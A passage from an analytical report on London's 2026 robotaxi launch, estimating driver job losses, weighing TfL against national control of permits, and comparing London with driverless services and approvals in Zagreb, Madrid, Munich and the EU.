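The cars would cover 2,000 to 3,000 shifts a day, or 14,000 to 21,000 a week. A driver who takes two days off works five shifts a week, so the cars would do the full-time work of 2,800 to 4,200 drivers.

The table applies the same assumptions to today's fleet, if it were driverless, and to a fleet with as many cars per resident as Waymo has run in San Francisco.

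| Driverless cars | Shifts covered per week | Full-time drivers needed for the same work | As a share of 45,000 Uber drivers | As a share of 105,000 minicab drivers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 210–315 | 42–63 | about 0.1% | about 0.05% |
| 1,000 | 14,000–21,000 | 2,800–4,200 | 6–9% | 3–4% |
| 11,000 | 154,000–231,000 | 30,800–46,200 | 68–103% | 29–44% |

Part-time work makes it harder to estimate how many people would be affected. If the average driver worked three shifts a week, 1,000 robotaxis would do the work of about 4,700 to 7,000 people. The lost work would probably be spread over many more drivers, each getting slightly fewer bookings.

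These estimates are probably too high for a given number of cars. A third shift would fall largely at night, when there are fewer passengers, and the cars need time for charging and cleaning. At six o'clock on a Friday evening, one robotaxi can replace only one driver, however long it works afterwards. Robotaxis would also displace fewer drivers if they created new demand. If a quarter of their trips did not replace minicab trips, 1,000 cars would displace 2,100 to 3,150 full-time drivers.

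ADCU warned that tens of thousands of drivers could lose their jobs. Under the table's assumptions, replacing 20,000 full-time drivers would take roughly 4,800 to 7,100 driverless cars. That is hundreds of times the present fleet, but far fewer cars per resident than San Francisco has, so the warning is a reasonable description of what a mature industry might do. Replacing 300,000 drivers, GMB's figure, would take about 71,000 to 107,000 cars across the country. City AM is surely right that the cars will not replace a workforce overnight.

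### The forecast of 38,000 new jobs

PHTM reported in June that the transport secretary, Heidi Alexander, called the Uber and Wayve partnership a "British success story" that could add £42 billion to the economy and create 38,000 high-skilled technology jobs. Wolmar, however, describes the forecast as 38,000 jobs from driverless cars in general by the middle of the next decade. His version is much more plausible, since the partnership's 15 cars are a very small base for that many jobs.

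Wolmar complains that Alexander never explained how the jobs would come about, and says she took the figure from "some hapless consultancy report". He also finds the figure counter-intuitive, because thousands of drivers would surely lose their jobs.

He is right to ask how the forecast was calculated. Without the calculation, nobody can tell which jobs it includes or whether it subtracts jobs lost. If £42 billion is a yearly figure, it comes to about £1.1 million for each new job, so most of it can't be wages, and it is a poor guide to how much workers would gain.

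But the loss of drivers' jobs doesn't show that the forecast is wrong. Britain could gain 38,000 jobs in software and engineering and still lose a larger number of driving jobs. It could also lose very few driving jobs if British companies mostly sold their technology abroad. Wayve's deal with Nissan, for example, is for cars to be sold in Japan and North America, so it would not take fares from London drivers.

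Under the worked example's assumptions, it would take between 9,000 and 14,000 driverless cars in Britain to displace 38,000 full-time drivers. Matching San Francisco's number of driverless cars per resident would take 11,000, near the middle of that range. So if the forecast counts only the jobs created, a large London fleet could by itself eliminate as many jobs as the forecast predicts.

The new jobs would also mostly go to different people. According to Matanović, Jonathan Reynolds, the business minister, told the Financial Times in July that innovation creates new opportunities and that embracing the change is the way to keep good jobs. That may be true of the economy as a whole, but a minicab driver would still need a way into a high-skilled technology job and something to live on while training for it.

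### Who would pay for a fair transition

The Committee and the unions want what they call a fair or just transition, meaning help for drivers who lose work to the cars. They differ on how binding it should be and who should pay:

- **The Committee** wants TfL to seek a fair transition and funding for the private hire trade.
- **GMB** wants the government to set up a fund for displaced workers, paid for by a levy on the companies that operate the technology. It also wants employers to have a legal duty to consult workers before automating their tasks.
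- **ADCU** wants the transition to be legally enforceable.

GMB welcomed the Committee's recommendation on 12 October. Wright said drivers would need retraining and redeployment, and urged TfL and the Department for Transport to start work before deployment, according to GMB London's *TfL urged to ensure London drivers are 'not left behind'*.

A levy fits Haydor's complaint about who takes the risks, but it would raise little money before deployment. If the government charged £1 a trip (nobody has proposed a rate) and each car made 20 trips a day, fifteen cars would raise about £110,000 a year. A thousand cars would raise £7.3 million a year, or about £2,600 for each of the 2,800 full-time drivers they might displace. That might pay for a short course but would not replace a year's income. If retraining starts early, as GMB wants, the money will have to come from another source at first.

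The duty to consult might not help Uber's drivers much either, because Uber can automate the work without converting anyone's job. It can buy robotaxis and send them some of the bookings. Lawmakers would have to write the duty to cover drivers who use their own cars and find work through an app.

In June, Khan told the London Assembly that an independent taskforce on AI and jobs, which he set up and Martha Lane Fox chairs, was considering the effect on minicab drivers, TaxiPoint reported. He was answering Elly Baker, Labour's transport spokesperson on the Assembly. In October, Baker said "we must not be afraid to say no to robocabs" if London can't make sure that they meet everyone's needs.

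Uber does not appear to have replied publicly to the Committee's proposal. But four months before the report, Annie Duvnjak, Uber's head of autonomous operations, said that she expected the numbers of human drivers and robotaxis to grow together as demand rose, and that people would be especially useful in poor weather and on complex routes, according to PHTM. Waymo's Ethan Teicher had made a similar point in February, saying, "We're not here to replace anyone."

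Duvnjak's prediction may hold for some years, but the work she expects people to keep could shrink as the software improves. Wayve's cars already run in wet weather, and the company promotes London's complex streets as the "ultimate testing ground" for its software, so it presumably doesn't intend to leave complex routes to human drivers permanently. Neither Duvnjak nor Teicher offered to pay for retraining.

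## Who should control robotaxis in London

Who regulates robotaxis will partly determine how many of them London's drivers compete with. TfL regulates the supervised rides because it issued the minicab licences. The national government would be the main regulator of driverless rides. TfL could refuse to let a service start, but it would have little control afterwards. The London Assembly Transport Committee and the Mayor, Sadiq Khan, want London to have more power.

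### Who decides what

Companies that follow the national testing rules don't need a permit to test self-driving cars without passengers. Connick told the Committee that the official code of practice encourages companies to work with TfL. But they don't always need its permission, as TfL (2025) acknowledged in a paper on its approach to the technology. Caroline Russell, the Green Party politician who chairs the Committee, complained to Jaffer in *Give TfL full control over driverless taxi trials, ministers urged* that the government had been "giving permission for the trials without TfL having any say". She is right that TfL has little say, but the trials mostly don't need ministers' permission either.

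TfL can, however, stop robotaxis from carrying passengers. It decided whether Uber and Wayve could start their supervised service, and it can suspend or revoke the licences. DVSA issues the permit for a driverless service, but cannot do so if TfL refuses consent. DVSA must also consult the road authority, which on most London streets is a borough council, but the council's objections are not binding.

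The London Assembly can question the Mayor and his officials and publish recommendations. It can't grant, refuse or change a permit.

The table compares the present powers with the Committee's proposal for the period after the full Automated Vehicles Act takes effect.

| Decision | Supervised rides on minicab licences | Driverless rides under pilot permits | Driverless rides under the Committee's proposal |
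|---|---|---|---|
| Letting a service start | TfL | DVSA, if TfL consents | TfL |
| Limiting the number of cars | TfL, which approved up to 15 | DVSA names the vehicles in the permit; TfL can refuse the application or later additions | TfL |
| Ending a service | TfL | DVSA, after considering TfL's views | TfL |

TfL's veto covers only passenger services. Jaffer reported that TfL's commissioner, Andy Lord, confirmed that a company could apply to use driverless vehicles for shopping or food deliveries without TfL's approval.

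### What TfL can do with a yes or no

TfL has six weeks to decide whether to consent, and it can only accept or refuse the application as it stands. It can't, for example, limit its consent to outer London. If it refuses without giving written reasons, the law treats the refusal as consent. A valid refusal ends the application, and the Act gives the company no specific right of appeal.

The Act doesn't list acceptable reasons for refusing. The guide for councils, *Automated passenger service permits*, suggests considering local transport policy, the number of vehicles, where they will run and what they will do between trips.

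Christina Calderato, TfL's strategy director, told the Committee that TfL could not put conditions on permits because it would not issue them. "We have no further ongoing role once vehicles are out on the street," she said, according to Wright. The Committee likewise described consent as TfL's only chance to have a say.

Both descriptions slightly understate TfL's power. Suppose a company wants 200 driverless cars and TfL thinks London should start with 50. Before the formal request arrives, TfL can warn the company that it will refuse anything larger. The company would probably then apply for 50. If it later wanted the other 150, DVSA would have to ask TfL for consent again. So TfL can already limit each company's fleet, if it decides on a limit early enough.

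TfL has much less power over the 50 cars once they are running. If they clogged the streets around a busy station, TfL could not order any of them off the road or keep them out of the area. It could refuse the next 150 cars, and it could complain to DVSA, which monitors permitted services and can restrict or suspend them. Because TfL also manages London's main roads, DVSA would almost certainly have to consult it as a road authority, but DVSA would decide whether to attach any conditions TfL asked for.

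### How politicians and officials responded to the launch

Heidi Alexander, the transport secretary, welcomed the September service as "a large milestone for the future of transport in London". The roads minister, Simon Lightwood, had already called self-driving vehicles "a transformative opportunity" when permit applications opened in May.

TfL was more guarded. It promised to "closely monitor" the robotaxis and "take immediate action if passenger safety is compromised", The Irish Times reported. TfL can keep that promise because Uber's cars are minicabs. If they were running without drivers under a national permit, TfL would have to ask DVSA to act.

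Prime Minister Andy Burnham does not appear to have taken a public position on the cars by early December. Citing the Financial Times, Wright wrote in October that Burnham's team "seems to have been uneasy" about the pace of the rollout, but his government has not withdrawn the permit scheme or changed its timetable.

Khan has made conflicting statements about whether he can control the cars. TaxiPoint's *Autonomous vehicle threat to 120,000 London private hire drivers raised* reports that he called the technology an opportunity and a challenge for London, and told the Assembly that "we have no regulatory powers over these automated vehicles". That is roughly true of test cars but not of passenger services, as Khan had acknowledged in a written answer published in December 2025. He said then that TfL's consent would depend on whether permits supported his transport strategy, and promised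 to work with the taxi trade and unions to limit the effect on jobs, TaxiPoint reported.

By 1 November 2026 he was lobbying for TfL to have more powers, according to an EconoTimes summary of a Guardian report. He raised the possibility of capping the number of robotaxis because of congestion, air quality and the livelihoods of taxi and minicab drivers. The report did not specify the size of the cap or when he wanted TfL to have the powers.

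Russell had responded a month before the launch, when TfL approved the cars. In the London Assembly's statement, she called the approval "not entirely unexpected", but said "we would not be expecting TfL to give consent at this stage" to fully autonomous operation because the Committee still had many questions about protecting passengers.

### Why the driverless cars were late

The government had promised commercial driverless pilots for spring 2026, but none took place. In late April, *Khan and Alexander face standoff over Robotaxi approval in London* (Stonham, 2026) described growing tension between the government, which wanted services that year, and TfL, which warned that no existing self-driving vehicle met its standards for carrying paying passengers. Lord had told the Assembly the same, according to TaxiPoint's *No autonomous vehicles currently meet TfL taxi and private hire licensing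 standards*.

His warning was less of an obstacle than it sounded, because a national permit exempts a car from the minicab rules. A driverless car that failed TfL's licensing standards could still carry passengers if TfL consented.

Anonymous sources then told the Financial Times that TfL was responsible for the missed target because it had refused to produce the guidelines companies needed. Kersley, whose investigation for The Londoner drew on sources at both TfL and the companies, blamed infighting at TfL, the limits of the technology and a Green Party power struggle at City Hall.

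Readers can't tell who the Financial Times' sources worked for, and both the government and the robotaxi companies had reasons to blame TfL. Kersley's account is more credible because he consulted more sides, although people inside TfL also had reasons to spread the blame. The Assembly can't hold up a permit, so a party struggle there could have caused delay only indirectly, perhaps by making TfL or the Mayor more cautious.

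The Financial Times' sources were right that TfL had not published the guidance. TfL sources told Jaffer in July that it would come "shortly". In October the London Assembly reported that TfL had promised guidance but given no timeframe, and Wright found that TfL was still drafting it. TfL does not appear to have published it by early December.

TfL had given companies some guidance by setting out five outcomes it wanted from self-driving services: safer roads, more efficient roads, better access for disabled people, lower emissions, and security against crime and terrorism. But the paper contains no thresholds, and a company could not use it to work out how many cars TfL would accept or in which parts of London.

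It is harder to say whether the missing guidance caused the delay. A refusal ends an application, and TfL can negotiate only before the formal request, so a sensible company would want to know TfL's terms before applying. However, TfL can't block a permit by not responding, because the law counts silence as consent. Companies also didn't need TfL's guidance to show the VCA that their cars could drive themselves, and none had completed even the first stage of approval for London by the launch.

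The spring target was close to impossible because the permit scheme only opened on 15 May. Even if a company had applied and DVSA had asked TfL for consent that day, TfL's six weeks to decide would have run until late June.

The Guardian's *London rollout of robotaxis delayed amid lack of guidance for firms* gave both regulatory and technical reasons for the delay, which is probably the best short explanation. Outsiders can't tell how much each contributed because TfL's internal arguments and the companies' test results are not public.

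### Where the permit applications stand

Three groups plan to run driverless services in London: Uber with Wayve, Waymo, and Freenow with Baidu. None had formally applied to the DVSA by 15 October, according to Wright.

This seems to conflict with a July statement by the industry body techUK that self-driving services would be a reality that year, pending TfL's approval of "the pilot applications now under consideration". techUK may have meant informal talks, since TfL sources confirmed that month that they were talking to potential operators. Or it may have meant the minicab licences for Wayve's cars, which TfL approved soon afterwards.

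In the spring, the government and parts of the industry suggested that driverless cars could be carrying Londoners by the end of 2026. The Next Web called this unlikely in September, and it now looks almost impossible. Even a company that applied the day after Wright's article would have had eleven weeks to satisfy the VCA, DVSA and TfL. No company appears to have announced a formal application by early December.

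Waymo has at least started to seek TfL's support. In September it published a "Vision for London", which said it was "ready to work with London to earn its consent". Uber and Wayve have a different advantage, because their supervised cars are already carrying passengers in London. The Next Web pointed out that these rides produce a record of how often safety drivers take over, and argued that the credibility of a future application would depend on that record.

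### The Transport Committee's inquiry

According to the terms of reference published by the Greater London Authority, the Committee set out to establish whether and how companies could get licences for robotaxis in London, and what the Mayor and TfL should do about them. It also planned to examine the effects on drivers' jobs, other road users and the Mayor's transport targets. The London Assembly (2026) then invited written evidence from anyone with knowledge of the subject.

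Public hearings began on 9 June. On 14 July the Committee questioned Calderato and Danny Price, who is responsible for regulatory compliance at TfL. It also heard from robotaxi companies, the taxi and minicab trades, the Department for Transport and experts from San Francisco and Oslo.

The inquiry was broad for a committee with no power over permits. But Russell had made up her mind about control before it ended, telling Jaffer that "TfL should have a licensing role" and that her Committee would make sure TfL defended London's powers. The recommendation therefore deserves weight for its arguments, not simply because it followed a long inquiry.

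The report came out on 12 October with a press release, the London Assembly's *DfT v TfL* (2026), whose title summed up the dispute. The Committee made separate recommendations for the pilot period and for afterwards.

For the pilots, it recommends that TfL use its power of consent carefully, with guidance that requires companies to show how they will share data, serve disabled passengers, protect people in the car and deal with the emergency services. This requires no change in the law, because TfL can refuse consent to a company that doesn't cooperate.

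The Committee regards the present scheme as a temporary arrangement for small trials. It wants the government to let TfL issue and withdraw permits and limit fleet sizes once the full Act takes effect. The London Assembly describes this as transferring the power "back" to TfL, presumably because a driverless minicab would have needed a TfL licence under the older law.

### The case for local control

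The Committee's case, which Wright found persuasive, starts from the fact that many of the problems robotaxis could cause are local. A car that stops in a bus lane delays the buses behind it, and 500 cars circling the West End affect traffic there. TfL runs London's buses and Underground, its traffic signals and its main roads, so it can see these effects and adjust the rest of the network. TaxiPoint's *Who should control London's robocabs?* emphasises this point, which is the strongest part of the case. DVSA has long experience of monitoring lorry and bus operators, but checking that operators maintain their vehicles properly takes different skills from managing traffic in London.

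The next premise, that consent is too weak a tool, is partly right. TfL can stop a bad service from starting and a fleet from growing, but it can't impose new terms on a service that has changed or turned out worse than expected. Nobody knows yet how driverless cars will behave in London, so it matters who can change the rules after the first few months.

Local control also makes sense only if TfL would use the powers well, and the case for that is weaker. More than two years after Parliament passed the Act in May 2024, TfL still had no published guidance on the one decision the Act gives it. techUK has urged TfL to build up its own expertise. Lord has said TfL must be able to enforce rules on commercial robotaxis and recover the cost of doing so, which suggests it could not take on the work within its existing budget.

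TfL also has a conflict of interest, though neither techUK nor BusinessLDN, the employers' group, raised it in their submissions. TfL collects fares from buses and the Tube, so it would lose money if many of their passengers switched to robotaxis. The national government has the opposite bias, since its ministers have repeatedly promoted the industry and their agency issues the permits. Both regulators have an interest in the outcome, but TfL answers to a Mayor elected by the people who will live with the traffic, which is an argument for giving it control.

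### The case for national control

Connick gave the government's reasons in his letter to the Committee. The Law Commissions had recommended a national scheme mainly because permits would require consistency and expertise, and national permits would mean the same safety standards across Great Britain.

The safety argument supports national testing of vehicles much better than it supports national control of passenger services. It would be wasteful, and probably dangerous, for every council in England to decide separately whether self-driving cars are safe. But the VCA makes that decision before DVSA issues the permit, so the government could leave the VCA in charge of safety and still let TfL issue the permits.

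techUK's argument is about consistency between places. It accepts that local authorities should consent to services and shape the questions that matter most locally, but wants TfL to follow national guidelines so that companies don't face "fragmented local variation". A company that could run one service under one set of rules would certainly save money. techUK's members include companies preparing to operate in London, so they would benefit directly.

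However, the current system already allows a lot of variation. Every licensing authority can refuse consent for almost any reason, as long as it gives the reason in writing. The Scottish and Welsh governments also decide on permits for taxi-like services in Scotland and Wales, so Britain already has three permitting authorities. London has slightly more people than Scotland and Wales combined. If companies can cope with separate authorities in those two countries, adding a fourth for Britain's biggest market seems unlikely to deter them.

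Lord gave a better argument for some national rules. Minicab drivers can get a licence from one council and work mainly in another, which makes enforcement difficult, and he warned that robotaxis could "potentially" cause the same problem. The pilot scheme should prevent this, because a service needs consent from every authority in whose area it operates. But if TfL took over permits in 2027, the law would still have to stop companies from getting an easier permit from a neighbouring authority and sending their cars into London.

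Richardson (2026), in *BusinessLDN response to the London Assembly Transport Committee investigation*, argued for speed. He asked for clear criteria, indicative timelines for decisions and a "predictable route to market", and warned that prolonged uncertainty could lead operators to choose other cities first. There is little evidence of this so far, as three groups were still preparing driverless services in London despite the delays. However, a company that chose another city without announcing it would be hard to notice.

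Richardson wants TfL and the Mayor to "actively shape" the conditions for robotaxis, and to set up a forum where operators, boroughs, disabled people's groups and the emergency services can deal with problems as services expand. He doesn't argue against local control, though his argument is sometimes grouped with that case. He even lists issuing permits among TfL's roles, which is wrong under the present scheme. TfL could meet most of his demands by publishing its criteria and keeping to a deadline, whoever issues the permit.

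On balance, the arguments favour leaving vehicle safety with the VCA and giving TfL control over the service, including the power to change or end it. The main risk is that TfL would be slow. The present law limits delay by treating silence as consent after six weeks, and a TfL permit would need a similar deadline.

### How a fleet limit might work

TfL has repeatedly asked for powers to manage the number of minicabs, but the government has preferred to let the market determine it. After TfL approved up to 15 Wayve cars, TaxiPoint asked whether this was an exception for a trial or the first successful limit on a minicab fleet, and predicted calls for a cap on ordinary minicabs too.

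The 15-car limit looks like an exception. TfL said on 28 September that it had cleared modifications to the vehicles for trials of up to 15 cars, according to EconoTimes. TfL can decide which modified cars are fit to be minicabs, but that power doesn't let it limit an operator with ordinary cars to 15.

A cap on driverless cars would be easy to understand and fairly easy to enforce. It would also address both of Khan's main concerns, traffic and drivers' livelihoods. But it would limit only the number of cars, and congestion depends on where and when they drive. A robotaxi circling empty near Oxford Street on a Saturday afternoon would count the same as one taking a nurse home across Havering at three in the morning.

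Richardson instead proposes strong controls on empty mileage, and road pricing that reflects congestion more accurately. Such a charge could make it expensive to run an empty car near Oxford Street and almost free in Havering. But it would do less than a cap to protect minicab drivers' incomes, because even a robotaxi that is always full and never causes a jam takes their fares.

TfL would also have to decide who got the places under a cap. If it gave them to whoever applied first, a company that arrived early could keep its rivals out for years. TfL could instead reserve some for newcomers or for services in areas with few buses, which would fit the Committee's wish to start from London's transport problems. Neither Khan nor the Committee appears to have suggested how large a cap should be.

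### The government's reply

The government had answered the demand for local control before the Committee published its report. When asked in June whether the government might make TfL the licensing authority, Connick wrote that there were "no plans to change these roles", though the government would keep them under review as deployments grew. A Department for Transport spokesperson later told Jaffer that no permit could go ahead in London without TfL's consent, and that Parliament had fully scrutinised this arrangement.

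Neither the government nor TfL appears to have published a formal response to the October recommendations, although Wright expected the recommendations to inform TfL's guidance. He also thought the case for local control should appeal to Burnham, a former mayor of Greater Manchester who has long argued for moving power out of government departments in London. To grant local control, Burnham would have to overrule the Department for Transport's stated position before his government settles the rules for 2027.

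## How the launch figured in Europe's self-driving debate

The Associated Press treated the London launch as a late arrival. Its report in Newsday said that robotaxis run without drivers in several cities in America and China, while Europe had been taking "a more cautious approach". Two weeks later, on 18 September, Euronews' *From Madrid to Zagreb, Europe's autonomous vehicles are multiplying* (2026) reported a wave of EU approvals and said regulators were embracing the technology "faster than expected".

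Both can be right, because the Associated Press compared how many services exist, while Euronews described how quickly permissions were arriving. They also covered different vehicles. Euronews' examples included Tesla's driver assistance and driverless lorries that run between the supermarket Lidl's warehouses, and approving either doesn't let anyone hail a driverless taxi.

London is an awkward test of EU policy because Britain left the EU in 2020 and makes its own rules. Uber and Wayve launched on minicab licences from TfL, and no EU body could have approved or stopped the service. Most of the important European decisions of 2026 also came before September, so the launch can't have caused them. At most, it might influence opinion. Uber's Sarfraz Maredia told Reuters, in Sandle's report, that the launch would "build credibility with consumers as well as with the government". Mejías Valencia's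 Reuters report on the robotaxi permit Spain issued later in September also mentioned London.

### What Europe was deciding

A company opening a driverless service in an EU country needs approval for the car, a traffic law that allows the car to run without a driver, and usually a licence to carry passengers. EU law mainly covers the approval of the car. *Autonomous vehicles*, by the law firm Simmons & Simmons, names Regulation 2018/858 as the legal basis for certifying new vehicle technologies, including automated driving.

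That certification, called type approval, normally lets a manufacturer sell a model across the whole EU. But Popa (2026), in *Europe's first truly driverless robotaxi is running in Croatia, on Chinese software*, reports that the only EU-wide route for fully automated cars is limited to 1,500 units a year, and that every other permission is valid only in the country that grants it. A driverless car that Croatia allows to carry passengers in Zagreb still needs Austria's permission to do so in Vienna.

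The limit doesn't restrict anyone yet, since European fleets have tens of cars at most, but it could within a few years. Verne, the Croatian company that runs the Zagreb service, and its Chinese software supplier Pony.ai want more than 2,000 robotaxis on European roads. With only one approved model, they would need two years' allowance. The limit might also discourage carmakers from designing a robotaxi for Europe now, even though they wouldn't reach it until later.

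On 8 June, the day Uber opened its London interest list, EU transport ministers signed a declaration on testing self-driving vehicles across borders. Katanich (2026), in *Robotaxis are coming to Europe*, counted 17 signatory countries, while the European Commission's *EU Ministers back cross-border initiative for autonomous vehicle testbeds* (2026) also lists Lithuania, for a total of 18. France, Germany, Italy and Croatia signed. Spain didn't, but it issued its robotaxi permit only three months later, so a missing signature doesn't indicate hostility.

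Germany, France and Luxembourg drafted the non-binding text, according to electrive's *17 EU member states eye ‘cross-border’ autonomous driving tests* (2026). The Council of the European Union's *EU Large-Scale Cross-Border Testbed initiative for autonomous vehicles* (2026) describes the text's two strands of work. In one, governments look for common criteria for admitting vehicles to the test areas and "strive for mutual recognition of approvals". In the other, they coordinate the planning, financing and tendering of projects.

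Mutual recognition would help robotaxi companies most, because Austria could accept Croatia's assessment of Verne's car and Verne wouldn't have to repeat it for Vienna. But the declaration focuses on public transport, freight and logistics, so robotaxis would benefit only if governments extended the same approvals to them. The initial funding is also modest. The EU set aside €20 million for digital infrastructure, while Verne alone has attracted more than €150 million of investment.

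Stéphane Séjourné, the European Commission's vice-president for industry, promised to update EU rules and help member states change their national road laws so that automated driving would be legal and companies could deploy it at scale, Eunews reported. The Commission has also invited cities to join a scheme called Autonomous Drive Ambition Cities, whose advertised benefits include more efficient public transport and better traffic management (European Commission, 2026). It isn't clear whether the package of vehicle rules before the European Parliament in December 2026 concerns self-driving at all, so it isn't evidence that the 1,500 limit will soon be removed.

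Britain and the EU do share one set of rules. On 24 June, a United Nations forum on vehicle standards, in which both take part, adopted the first global regulations for fully driverless systems. Manufacturers must present a safety case and run a safety management system, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) describes the regulations as "preventing fragmented national approaches".

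The UN regulations on automated driving could save a company from preparing different evidence for every regulator, but they won't by themselves let it carry passengers, because governments still control their own traffic laws and taxi licences. The FIA, the international federation of motoring clubs, welcomed the regulations but warned in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026) against treating them as "definitive validation of this technology".

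### The dispute over Tesla

Europe's fiercest argument about self-driving in 2026 was over Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), which is a driver-assistance system despite its name, not a robotaxi. The Next Web's *Slovenia becomes the sixth EU country to clear Tesla’s FSD* puts it at Level 2 on the industry's scale of automation, so the person at the wheel is still the driver.

The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved the system on 10 April after an 18-month review. AutoConnectedCar's *Autonomous & Self-Driving Vehicle News* (2026) reports that the review covered 1.6 million kilometres of European driving and 4,500 tests on closed tracks. RDW relied partly on Article 39, an exception in EU law for new technology that the existing rules don't cover. Other countries can then recognise the approval, as Lithuania did in May. By September six countries had cleared the system, and an EU-wide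 vote was due in October.

The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a Brussels group that campaigns for safer roads, objected early. Its *Tesla approval pushes Europe towards a road safety cliff edge* (2026) warned that "an unelected committee meeting behind closed doors" might soon allow hands-off driving in cities and on rural roads across Europe, based on one national approval. On 30 June, ETSC wrote to EU transport ministers, arguing that a crash in the United States had exposed a gap in European oversight.

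Calling the committee "unelected" is a little unfair, since its members represent elected governments. The complaint about relying on one approval is stronger. A country that recognises the Dutch approval is accepting RDW's judgement, so six countries do not amount to six separate opinions. Lithuania took this route, as the Lithuanian public broadcaster LRT (2026) explained. The Next Web also noted the political effect, which is that a government will find it harder to vote against a system already in use in a neighbouring country.

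The 1.6 million kilometres of road data in RDW's long review can't show whether Tesla's system makes crashes causing serious injury or death more or less common. American drivers average about five times that distance for each such crash. The track tests may still have revealed particular faults.

ETSC's objection could come up again with robotaxis. If EU countries achieve the June declaration's goal of mutual recognition, one regulator's mistake could spread across Europe as quickly as a sound decision.

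Otherwise the two disputes are separate. The October vote could not have made Tesla responsible for the driving or let an owner sleep in the back, whatever the result. But people could easily confuse the two. For example, Newmobility.news' *Mercedes receives approval for point-to-point driving assistance* reported that the Dutch car-sharing company MyWheels plans to put at least 50 Teslas with the system into its shared fleet in 2026. Customers will hire a car that steers itself, but each customer will be the driver and carry the risk.

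### London, Zagreb, Madrid and Munich

The table compares London's service with three in the EU. Zagreb appears twice because Verne runs supervised rides for the public and separate driverless tests.

| City | Who runs it | Safety driver | Fare | Legal basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| London | Uber, with Wayve's software | Yes | Same as an ordinary Uber | Minicab licences from TfL |
| Zagreb, public rides | Verne, with Pony.ai's software; bookings through Verne or Uber | Yes | €1.99 at launch through Verne's app; Uber quotes its own price | Croatian rules that require an operator aboard |
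| Zagreb, driverless tests | Verne and Pony.ai | No | None reported | Croatian rules for testing prototypes |
| Madrid | AVOMO, with WeRide's software; bookings through Uber | Yes, during testing | No paid rides at the permit stage | National permit from Spain's traffic authority |
| Munich | Waymo, planned for late 2027 | At first, then none | Not announced | Not announced; presumably Germany's 2021 law on autonomous driving |

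Zagreb is ahead of London by almost every measure. Verne began carrying customers there on 8 April with about ten cars. AFP's *Europe's first commercial robotaxi service rolls out in Croatia* (2026) described a ride in May on which the operator never had to step in, although the car braked suddenly when an oncoming vehicle veered into the wrong lane. About 300 people could use the service and 4,000 were waiting for access. Verne's chief executive, Marko Pejković, said the €1.99 fare was meant to attract users and would rise.

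Uber added Verne's robotaxis in Zagreb to its app on 19 August, two weeks before it launched in London. Reuters' *Uber launches autonomous rides in Zagreb, its first in Europe* (2026) reported that a licensed operator would be aboard at first. According to The Next Web's *Uber’s first European AV rides go live in Zagreb*, Verne owns and runs the cars and Uber only supplies customers, which differs from the arrangement in London.

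A week after the London launch, Verne removed the operator from the car. Alvarez (2026), in *First driverless robotaxi in Europe*, describes test rides on a 22-kilometre route between Verne's headquarters, a business district and the airport, with staff watching remotely. A large screen has replaced the front passenger seat.

Reports differ on who can ride. Popa wrote that passengers book the driverless cars through Uber, but Alvarez described invited passengers only. Mrazović (2026) rode in one in October for the Croatian news agency HINA and reported in *Volan ostaje, vozača nema* ("The steering wheel stays, the driver is gone") that the service was still in testing. Verne plans to start with its own employees and open to the public in 2027 with 30 cars. Mrazović's account is the most reliable because he both rode in a car and interviewed the company. Euronews' *Look, no hands* (2026) also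 describes a driverless ride in October, so journalists could ride before most Zagreb residents could.

The public service is also smaller than "Europe's first commercial robotaxi service" suggests. Verne told Mrazović that it had completed more than 5,000 rides since April, or about 27 a day. That is fewer than three per car if the fleet still had ten cars. The cars had also covered more than 200,000 kilometres by early September. Even if all 5,000 rides had covered the full airport route, the cars would have driven nearly half of that distance without a passenger. Much of this driving without passengers was probably testing.

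Madrid is at an earlier stage. In September Spain's traffic authority gave WeRide, Uber and the fleet operator AVOMO the country's first national permit for Level 4 passenger cars, which can drive without human help within set limits. The permit covers 20 cars for mapping and testing, each with a specialist aboard, according to The Next Web's *Spain gives WeRide and Uber its first permit*. The companies expected to offer paid rides by the end of 2026 if they met the remaining requirements. AVOMO already looks after about 400 robotaxis in Austin and Atlanta.

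Waymo announced in August that it would map Munich and aim to open a driverless service there towards the end of 2027, its first in the EU. On 18 November, the trade magazine Autohaus ran a headline on its *Autonomes Fahren in Europa* page about an Uber pilot project in the city. Katanich had expected cars there with software from the Chinese firm Momenta.

Britain's permit scheme would, in principle, have allowed driverless passenger trips from May. Croatia had them first, under rules meant for testing prototypes. A small trial therefore does not need a purpose-built law, though a company could hardly build a permanent business on a prototype exemption.

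### Whether Europe is behind

People who say that Europe is behind on self-driving cars usually argue that driverless services are common in America and China but almost absent from Europe, that regulation is the reason, and that looser rules would close the gap.

They are right about the numbers. Katanich reported in June that Waymo has around 3,000 driverless cars, Baidu's Apollo Go reports a similar fleet in 27 Chinese cities and Dubai, Pony.ai has about 1,700 and WeRide around 1,000. These are mostly the companies' own figures, but they fit the International Energy Agency's (IEA) estimate that about 8,000 such cars were operating in China and the United States by the end of 2025. The only robotaxi rides in Europe were Verne's test rides, although a Norwegian bus had also begun running without a safety driver by early May, according to a headline in electrive.

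The leaders' fleets are still small. Eight thousand cars is less than a fifth of the number of drivers Kersley counted on Uber in London alone. Progress there is also uneven: Autohaus reported in a headline on 18 November that Waymo had stopped its robotaxis on American motorways.

National rules slow companies that want to expand. Katanich names differing permits, approval procedures and data requirements as one of the industry's biggest hurdles, and Claims Journal (2026) reported in May that Verne's operator was aboard to comply with local regulations. Verne is also developing a two-seat robotaxi without a steering wheel or pedals, and Mrazović reported that Croatia has no rules under which it could run. Verne has drawn €89.7 million to develop that car from Croatia's recovery plan, which the EU finances, and says it would repay the money if required.

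But Verne was able to put a different car on the road, and its operator left within about five months. Germany passed its driverless vehicle law in 2021, five years before Waymo chose Munich. If the law had been the main obstacle, someone should have opened a German robotaxi service by now.

Europe has few companies that could run a driverless taxi. The service in Zagreb uses Pony.ai's software and the one in Madrid uses WeRide's. Planned services in Switzerland will use Baidu's, and those in Luxembourg will use Pony.ai's. Developers began in their home markets, where they had investors, staff and road data, and came to Europe later. Wayve is the obvious exception. It developed in Britain, which lets companies test with a driver aboard without a special permit. Supporters of looser rules could cite Wayve, but one company is weak evidence that such rules help.

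Filip Cindrić, Verne's operations director, thinks that depending on other companies' software won't matter, because all self-driving systems will soon be more or less the same. Verne plans to compete on what passengers can do during the trip, such as watching films. If he is wrong, a few foreign suppliers could set prices for European operators.

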